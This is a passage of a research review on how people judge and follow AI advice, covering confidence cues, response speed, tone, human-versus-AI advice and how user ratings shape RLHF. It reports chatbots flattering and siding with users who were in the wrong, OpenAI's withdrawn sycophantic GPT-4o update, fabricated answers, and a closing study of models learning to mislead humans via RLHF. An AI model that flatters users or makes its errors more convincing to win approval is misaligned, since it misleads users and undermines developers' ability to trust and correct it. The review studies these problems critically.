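These models are several generations old, but newer research suggests the models' side of the comparison has not changed much. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that the AUC of models' confidence is still mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At that level, a model that flagged every answer it had low confidence in would still miss many errors and flag many right answers. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

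Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written down an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. They do not test either hypothesis.

### Speed and apparent ease

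People who are sure of an answer tend to give it quickly, and observers know this. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, asked people to watch an agent make choices and rate how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. In the first of their seven experiments, 113 participants watched an agent decide which of two grainy images contained a faint pattern of stripes. The researchers presented the agent as another person in some rounds and as a robot in others, but generated its behaviour in the same way for both.

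Faster choices looked more confident. Right choices also looked more confident than wrong ones (55 versus 45), and right choices looked even more confident when the pattern was easy to see. These are sensible inferences about people, but a chatbot's speed depends on things like the model, the length of the answer and how busy the servers are.

The robot seemed more confident than the person (54 against 46), although it performed no better. Colombatto and Fleming found a similar difference (57 against 48) when they removed the pictures and the agents differed only in their labels, "another participant" and "a computer algorithm". The difference disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face, perhaps because people don't expect computers to be good at that.

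To test whether expectations cause the effect, the researchers had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback on every choice. In the next phase, both algorithms were right 65% of the time and participants got no feedback. Participants still judged the algorithm that had done better before to be slightly more confident (59 against 55).

In another experiment, the agents chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Faster answers again looked more confident. But right answers looked more confident than wrong ones mainly when the populations were very different, which is when participants would be most likely to know the answer themselves. When the populations were closer and participants needed help, an agent's apparent confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

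Colombatto and Fleming tested whether people responded differently to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm or from a person. After making their own choices about the striped images, 52 people saw advice and could revise their choices. When the advice disagreed with them, the odds that they would switch were about four times as high if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. People don't necessarily believe an advisor that seems confident, and this result doesn't show that they follow fast advisors more, because the advice appeared without a response time.

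Evidence from actual chatbots suggests that users do not always judge faster answers to be better. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin found the answers less thoughtful than did people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Trust was high regardless of the wait, although some people who waited 20 seconds grew impatient or wondered whether the connection had failed.

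*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared bit by bit, or displayed the stored one all at once. For answers to the same question, instant display lowered the chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. For 265 answers, visitors saw exactly the same text both ways. These answers won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared bit by bit and 29% when they appeared all at once.

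Voters explained these choices as if they were based on content. They were more likely to call an instant answer superficial or incorrect, and less likely to call it complete, than a slower one, even when the wording was the same. The reasons people give for preferring an answer may therefore be poor evidence of what influenced them.

But a slow answer had no detectable advantage over a fast one when both appeared gradually on screen. The data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait. So the penalty for instant answers seems to come from the lack of a gradual display, not from speed itself. Visitors may have thought that less work went into an instant answer, or they may have skimmed it because it arrived as a block. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

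The results don't necessarily contradict Colombatto and Fleming's, because an instant answer can look both confident and careless. But they do mean we can't assume that speed makes people believe a chatbot.

### Conversational style

A chatbot also responds to what the user has just said, as an attentive person would. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who study communication, tested whether this makes people more likely to believe false health claims. McVerry (2026) describes their experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each picked a question from a list, received an incorrect answer in a more or less conversational style, and rated the chatbot's credibility.

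Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Some of the claims were extreme, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational manner weakens the "negative machine heuristic", their name for the low opinion people normally have of machines' intuition and judgment.

The experiment also varied whether participants could check the answer. One group had no way to check, and another saw a small icon that warned of possible errors. A third group could press a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to press it before going on. The icon alone made no difference to trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those given the choice pressed it.

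People who chose to check may already have been suspicious, so their lower trust doesn't by itself prove that checking works. The group that had to check is a fairer comparison because it includes people who would not have checked otherwise. In both groups, the button encouraged caution but also gave people evidence about the answer, much as Jones and colleagues' feedback did, so they no longer had to judge by the advisor's manner.

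Every answer in this experiment was wrong, so the result can't show that a conversational style makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong. The style may make both more believable by the same amount, in which case making a reliable chatbot more conversational would lead people to accept more good advice.

### Advice that fits common sense

Users can also judge advice by whether it sounds plausible. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults read conversations between a patient and an advisor, described as a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some participants saw advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol. Others saw advice that the researchers considered accurate but unexpected, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates.

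Participants rated the expected advice as more credible. Whether the advice was expected affected their ratings about as much as the advisor's identity did, and sometimes more. The effect was stronger for a patient with chest discomfort. The expected advice in that case was to go to the emergency room, and the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

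Unlike an answer's length or speed, its plausibility bears on whether it is true. Readers can use plausibility to reject the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. But judging plausibility depends on what the reader already believes, so it fails when the common belief is wrong, which is when people most need advice. Caution could also explain the chest pain result. A needless trip to hospital does far less harm than an untreated heart attack, so a reader might reject the reassuring advice even while thinking it probably correct.

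### Why the evidence on tone conflicts

Steyvers and colleagues found that expressing doubt in an answer strongly lowered people's belief in it, and Liao and Sundar found that a conversational manner raised belief. Participants in the investment study were more willing to use the extroverted advisor, although it did not detectably help them more. However, Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had little influence on trust in medical chatbots.

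In these experiments, "tone" covers different things, including stated confidence and friendliness. "I am not sure that the answer is A" gives users a reason to be less confident in A, but a friendly manner is not evidence about whether A is right. The experiments also differ in how well they isolate tone. Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence while keeping the question and the answer the same, which the medical survey did not do.

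Participants' knowledge may also matter. Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice questions were so hard that participants had little except the wording to judge by, whereas many readers in the medical survey could recognise a bad answer about heartburn. If people rely on tone when they can't judge the content, tone should have more influence on people who know less about the subject. No experiment described here varies both tone and knowledge, so this is a conjecture.

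The other signs also have gaps in their support:

| Sign | What experiments show | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Longer explanation | People think the answer more likely to be right | That they act on it more often |
| Stated confidence | People think the answer more likely to be right | That it has less effect on people who know the subject |
| Quick response | Simple agents seem more confident | That people believe or follow a faster chatbot more |
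| Text that unfolds on screen | People prefer it to the same text shown at once | Whether they credit the effort or read more carefully |
| Conversational style | People find false health claims more credible | That it affects false claims more than true ones |
| Fit with common sense | People find the advice more credible | How often this leads them to reject sound advice from a chatbot |

Most of these experiments measured ratings or votes. People might rate a longer answer more highly and still make the same decision they would have made after a shorter one.

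### The loss of doubt

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know something when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline any question, and some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun.

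In the first experiment, participants without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with access. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded answers from the model. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The next three experiments added financial stakes for half of the participants, who won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost money if they declined. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

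| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Many people who could consult the AI therefore gave a wrong answer where they would otherwise have given a right one. People also gave wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know".

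Their confidence moved in the opposite direction. Marcoccia and colleagues measured it only in the second experiment, where unpaid participants rated their confidence in their answers at an average of 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. A small part of this gap must come from people who declined to answer and so reported little confidence. Even if all of them had reported zero, confidence in the remaining answers without the AI would have averaged only about 36.

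The researchers chose these questions because the AI got them wrong. Such details seldom appear in written text, so the model tended to make up an answer. Some participants got the answer that the uniform was blue and others that it was yellow, when it was white and red. The fall in accuracy is unsurprising, since the AI was nearly always wrong. The researchers' scoring would accept one or two of the 18 recorded answers, such as a green turtle, so someone who copied every answer would have been right about 6% to 11% of the time. The unpaid participants' accuracy was close to that.

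The drop from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in general. If the AI had usually been right about films, participants would probably have become more accurate, and declining less often would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues also checked three better-known models. These often got most of the questions right, but all three failed one about a car in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

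Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the participants' behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This is true of the tool but not necessarily of the participants, who didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. In the unpaid groups, a wrong answer cost nothing, so there was no reason to decline. For the paid groups, if *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected gain from giving it is

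0.10p − 0.10(1 − p) = 0.20p − 0.10 dollars

This is positive whenever *p* is above one half. A participant who had found chatbots right more often than not would have been reasonable to give the AI's answer. Doing so would not automatically count as overreliance by the standard of Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner.

In the experiments, the AI gave mostly false details on six questions in a row, yet participants still gave an answer almost every time and felt surer of it. Evidently, the false answers had no sign of falsehood clear enough to make participants say "I don't know" again. But because the AI wasn't reliably right on any question, the data can't show whether participants would have followed right answers more readily, so they give no estimate of D.

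Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In the third experiment, payment reduced the number of questions on which people with AI access asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer more often when paid, and the increase was about the same as for people without the AI. Still, under the payment rule, paid participants with AI access would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

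Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They acknowledge that people may instead trust the AI, or find it easier to commit once they see any answer. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give one group the AI's full sentence and another only the word "blue", then compare how often each group declines to answer. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded more people than bare hints did, which is some reason to expect wording to matter. However, their participants had already chosen an answer, and most were defending it.

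## Whether what people say about an advisor matches what they do

Much of the evidence so far consists of ratings, which matter for users' safety only to the extent that they correlate with behaviour. Kopka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between trust in health advice and switching to it, which gives a rough idea of that extent. Suppose that half of all users follow a given advisor, and that anything that raises trust raises following at the rate this correlation implies. If people trusted a second advisor one standard deviation more, the share who followed it would be only about 17 percentage points higher (0.35 × 0.5). An experiment would need about 120 people per advisor for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and about 500 if trust differed by half a standard deviation.

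Equal ratings don't guarantee equal reliance either, because whether people follow advice also depends on what they already know and what else they can do. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who got feedback said they were about equally willing to follow the helpful and mixed advisors. They followed the helpful one more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Preferring humans and listening to machines

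Kappes and colleagues (2026), at City St George's, University of London, asked whether people who dislike AI advice take less of it. Their three investment experiments had more than 1,250 participants. A Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor, and could revise their decision, with real money at stake. Most preferred a human advisor, but AI advice changed their decisions about as much as human advice did.

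An earlier conference poster by Musso and Kappes, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), gives more detail on what were probably the first two experiments. In the first, 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in the second, 578 people played 26 rounds. Participants in the first experiment gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, which is between the averages that Bailey and colleagues found for advisors with neutral and favourable descriptions.

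Participants preferred humans only slightly, averaging 56.8 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 meant indifference. A preference this weak would hardly make a visible difference in advice-taking even if people acted on it consistently. Participants with a strong preference for either humans or AI did give more weight to advice from the source they preferred. Musso concludes that preferences "barely matter", but this result suggests that strong ones do.

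The way the researchers asked about preferences may explain part of the gap. They asked participants to compare a human with an AI, but each participant then had only one advisor and had to decide whether its recommendation was useful. People's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. Kappes and colleagues compare this to a student who would rather watch a video but learns more from a text.

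Random assignment also prevented people who dislike AI from acting on that dislike in the most obvious way, by asking someone else. People who choose their own advisor might avoid AI advice altogether, including good advice. Kappes and colleagues note that young people in Britain and the United States dislike AI more than older people do but also use it more. Dislike therefore doesn't keep young people away from AI, but it could still affect how much they use it, because age groups differ in many other ways.

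*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a bank, complicates the finding of equal influence. Customers followed investment advice more when a human worked with the AI than when the advice came from the AI alone. The paper attributes this largely to the human's presence, which made the advice more appealing. The source of advice can therefore affect behaviour, at least when customers make decisions about their own savings.

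### Does distrust protect anyone?

Kappes and colleagues warn that disliking AI won't protect people from its mistakes. Their results make this plausible, but their study compared advice from AI and humans without comparing good advice with bad. If the AI's recommendations were as useful as the human's, people who disliked AI were right to take them.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every relevant respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered the share who chose the better fund by almost 30 points.

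The chatbot may have gained more for the worse fund because it had more people to win over, not because it argued better. If 60% of people would have chosen the better fund unaided, the honest chatbot could win over the other 40% and the dishonest one could win over the 60%. Gains of 20 and 30 points would then mean that each persuaded half of the people it could have won over. The 60% is only an illustration, but on that assumption people resisted bad advice no more than good advice.

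Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice. According to a press release from the researchers' university (University of Bayreuth, 2026), this disclosure did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. The study had 3,700 participants and real incentives, so a large protective effect would probably have shown up.

But a disclosure may fail because it doesn't make people distrustful. They may skim it, or assume that a bank wouldn't recommend a clearly inferior fund. To find out whether distrust itself protects people, researchers would also have to measure how much the disclosure lowered trust. Some of Lit and colleagues' participants followed security advice they distrusted, but they had little alternative, whereas participants in the fund experiment could easily choose the other fund.

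Distrust based on an advisor's own errors seems to affect what people do more than a general dislike of AI does. In Jones and colleagues' study, students were much less likely to give up a right answer they were confident in once feedback had shown them the advisor's errors. A general dislike of AI applies equally to its right and wrong answers, so even someone who acted on it would take less good advice as well as less bad. For distrust to protect people without making them reject good advice, it has to rise when the advice is bad.

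Greubel and colleagues also found that human advisors with an incentive to persuade influenced people significantly less than the chatbot did. This differs from the equal influence in Kappes and colleagues' experiments and the advantage of human involvement at the bank. The chatbot in the fund experiment was built to promote a particular choice, while the investment games used recommendations that people could accept or ignore. The contrast fits Jones and colleagues' finding that a conversation persuades more than a bare hint, although the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

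### Higher ratings and the same donations

In Kappes and colleagues' experiments, people preferred one source but followed both equally. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch, but with the preference reversed.

The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked each of them how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision with real money. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Those with an advisor stated a provisional amount before the discussion. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisors.

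Participants rated the chatbot much more highly. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations (d).

| Rating | Chatbot | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthy | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Convincing advice | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Reliable information about the charity | 4.59 | 3.21 | 0.77 |
| Agreed with and reassured the participant | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |

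Some of this was justified, because the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. The human advisors were ordinary participants with no special knowledge. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking with a human, even though they had been told so. The main results were the same among those who believed it.

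Average donations were £25.80 after talking with the chatbot, £28.30 after talking with a human and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences is statistically significant. The data don't rule out an effect, although the paper's full title states that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. A rough 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's effect, compared with no advice, runs from a £10 reduction, about a third of the average donation, to a £1 increase. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data are only 2.4 times as probable if the chatbot had no effect as if it had one.

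Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. When the advisors named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. If a generous person gives less after such a suggestion and a stingy one gives more, the average may barely change. Participants said the chatbot had changed their minds slightly more than the human had (2.92 against 2.43, p = 0.048). But most apparently stayed close to their original plans, since the provisional amount accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in final donations.

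This may be because people already know how much they care about a charity and about their own money. An investor who is unsure which fund to buy has more use for advice. People can rate a conversation as very helpful even if they didn't need it to decide, so the donation study can't show that people ignore advisors they trust when the advice concerns facts.

### Why agreement can pass for honesty

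When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how it would divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested giving little more than a third of that. The researchers think it adapted to the user's point of view. They used an AI system to classify the transcripts and found that 87% of the chatbot advisors affirmed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human ones. Almost no advisors openly challenged the participant (0% of the chatbots and 3% of the humans).

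The researchers measured sycophancy by how far participants thought the advisor agreed with and reassured them. The word usually also implies that an advisor sacrifices accuracy to please the user, but the scale doesn't measure this because a donation has no correct amount. The more sycophantic participants thought an advisor was, the less manipulative they found it, with a correlation of −0.41 for the chatbot and −0.40 for humans.

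The experiment did not vary how agreeable the advisor was, so the correlation doesn't show that agreement lowers suspicion. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might rate everything about it favourably. Very few people felt manipulated at all, with average ratings of 1.41 for the chatbot and 1.58 for the human, near the bottom of the scale. Still, it makes sense that agreement would lower suspicion, because people notice manipulation most easily when someone pushes them away from their own plan. A user who relies on feeling pushed will get no warning when an advisor endorses a mistaken plan.

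### Willingness to act on legal advice

Some studies ask people whether they would act on advice, which sounds closer to behaviour than asking whether they trust it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) did this with 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. A version of ChatGPT answered all 18, and three lawyers each answered the six in their own field. Participants read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

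| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT | Lawyers | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | < 0.001 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.28 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.002 |

Participants were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's answers than on lawyers' answers when they didn't know who had written them. The difference was no longer significant when the answers were labelled with their source, mainly because participants then rated the lawyers' answers higher.

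In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer and did slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59). As with Shekar and colleagues' medical answers, recognising who wrote an answer is a different skill from recognising good advice.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the advice, so we don't know whether participants preferred the better answers. Two of the published examples give some cause for concern. In one, someone said their parent had got stuck on a speed bump, blocked the road and received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the law's name and suggested a defence, while the lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. In the other, a council had rejected the colour and material of a planned fence. ChatGPT advised complying, while the lawyer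 explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs no permission. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

The preference may also have an ordinary cause. Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers began with a phrase such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". The researchers removed these phrases for the third experiment, but in the first two they could have misled people who did not know the source. The lawyers' answers were longer (170 words on average, against 124), so length can't explain the preference in the way Steyvers and colleagues' results would suggest. ChatGPT's text was harder to read, and the researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

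The participants who rated the legal advice had no dispute of their own, and none had to pay a court fee or confront a neighbour. Their answers to "I would feel confident acting on the advice" are therefore ratings of the advice, not records of what they did with it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarises a meta-analysis, separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders, who evaluate it without acting on it, as the legal participants did.

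### Following personal advice outside the laboratory

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) looked at what happened after people received advice. Their main findings are in the paper's title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Maier and colleagues cite it as evidence that many people report following a chatbot's advice. This evidence is closer to behaviour than answers to a hypothetical question, but it still depends on what people say they did.

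If people follow advice and feel no better, the advice may have been poor, or they might have done the same thing without it. Sound advice about a job or relationship may also have too small an effect to change overall well-being. The result is a reason not to assume that advice helped just because people followed it. It doesn't show whether users can tell good personal advice from bad. Testing that would require giving people advice of different quality and comparing what they did with it.

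### Where the studies fall

Users' ratings may or may not track an advisor's quality, and the same is true of their behaviour, which gives four combinations. Few studies varied the advisor's quality and measured both ratings and behaviour, so the table has few entries.

| | Behaviour tracks quality | Behaviour does not track quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings track quality** | Jones and colleagues, with feedback; Pescetelli and Yeung, without feedback (tentatively) | Jones and colleagues, second experiment, without feedback (in part) |
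| **Ratings do not track quality** | No clear case | Takayanagi and colleagues (tentatively) |

The placement of Pescetelli and Yeung's study is tentative because the difference in stated trust fell just short of significance. If that counts as no difference, the study moves into the empty cell. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, students noticed that the helpful advisor made fewer errors, yet followed all three advisors about equally. The placement of Takayanagi and colleagues' investment study is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers did not directly measure whether participants followed the advice.

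The case in the empty cell could occur. Someone who rejects individual errors without keeping count of them would follow a better advisor more often but rate both advisors the same. The puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's study may have done this, since they overrode faulty answers more often than correct ones, but the reported results do not include ratings of the assistant.

Most of the other studies lack something that the table requires:

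| Study | Why it cannot be placed |
|---|---|
| Kappes and colleagues | Compared human with AI advice, not good with bad |
| Maier and colleagues | The decision had no correct answer |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Did not assess accuracy or observe behaviour |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Following and well-being do not show whether users distinguished good advice from bad |
| Greubel and colleagues | Varied quality and observed choices, but the main results concern behaviour, not ratings |
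| Denecke and Gabarron; Shekar and colleagues | Varied quality but collected only judgments and stated intentions |
| Lit and colleagues | Trust fell with bad advice, but the reported counts of following cover only the bad advice |

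## Whether user ratings reward the worse advisor

Developers use people's ratings to train the next version of an advisor. If users can't judge its quality, training will favour whatever else wins their approval, which might be an outgoing manner like that of the extroverted advisor in the investment study.

### How an advisor learns from people's choices

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers turn a language model into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, people see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the assistant so its answers score higher.

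The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Now suppose that raters give quality a weight of 0.2 and manner a weight of 0.8. Answer A is one unit better in quality, and answer B is one unit better in manner:

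score of A − score of B = 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.35

The better answer wins only about 35% of comparisons. With enough comparisons, the preference model will learn the same weights, because its training data records which answers people chose, not which were right. An advisor that only maximised the score would write answers like B every time, not just 65% of the time.

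These raters don't dislike quality. If A and B had the same manner, they would choose A 55% of the time. The effect of training on quality therefore depends on whether better answers also tend to please. Suppose quality and manner each have a standard deviation of 1 across the answers an advisor might give, and their correlation is ρ. The covariance between an answer's score and its quality is then

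0.2 + 0.8ρ

If quality and manner are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality, though only a quarter as much as it improves manner. If ρ is below −0.25, choosing this way makes the advice worse. So raters who pay little attention to quality will miss many errors, but they reward worse advice only if better advice pleases them less.

### Siding with the user in a dispute

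Better advice is likely to please users less in personal disputes, where they may need to hear that they are in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts by Reddit users whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases on average.

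Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how people respond to such advice. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply. One version of the reply, by OpenAI's GPT-4o, sided with the writer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that GPT-4o produced the other version by rewriting its reply to make the Reddit readers' argument in its own style. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

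The table shows how much participants' ratings changed when the advisor sided with them. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
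| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Quality ratings rose by 9% to 15% across the experiments. In the first experiment and the live conversations, trust rose by 6% to 9% and willingness to return by 13%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the critical advisor apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one.

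People didn't seem to notice the flattery. According to the preprint, they mentioned the advisor's objectivity about equally often whether or not it sided with them. Similarly, participants in the donation study found an advisor less manipulative the more they thought it agreed with them.

The first two experiments come closest to showing that ratings favour worse advice, because outside judges had already decided against the user. However, the judges were Reddit readers, and whether somebody should apologise is a moral question whose answer can't be checked. In the live conversations, nobody had judged the participants' conflicts. The researchers asked for ambiguous disputes, and the critical advisor had to find fault with everyone, so the sycophantic advisor may have given some participants the better advice.

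None of the experiments included a neutral advisor, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise, though a preference model would learn to favour agreement either way.

The gap was also fairly small. In the live conversations, the confidence interval for quality implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ratings are roughly normal, a random user of the sycophantic advisor would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical advisor about 59% of the time, compared with 65% for the worse answer in the worked example. A preference model can still learn from a 59% win rate if it has plenty of comparisons.

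### What Claude's users approve of

Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, lets users give a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated system to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot.

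Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of these problems received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held across subjects. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote out romantic messages in full and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send them with little or no change. Some people later told Claude they regretted sending messages it had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given straight after an answer can't reflect later regret.

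Only distorted beliefs directly concern whether the advice was correct, since a user who lets Claude make a decision may give up some independence and still get sound advice. Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs was also uncommon, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

The ratings can't show that the risky content caused the approval. People who confide in a chatbot may like it more to begin with, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. So Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model on artificial prompts. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes ranked the riskier answer higher. The researchers think this may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but they acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish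 to defer.

### When OpenAI gave user ratings more influence

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o, partly because of how the company had used ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version, which reached users on 24 and 25 April, flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, the company said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

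Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company decided to release the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

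By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in a 2025 thread of the same name on its forum) and promised changes to training and to the hidden instructions. A few days later, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when trials with users look good.

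The account shows that a trial with real users can favour a version that its developer soon judges worse. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed to the problem. User feedback misled the company during the trial, but it was also among the signals that OpenAI monitored over the weekend before deciding to withdraw the update.

### An early test of whether training makes errors harder to spot

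An advisor could also win approval by making its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect, using small models that are now several generations old.

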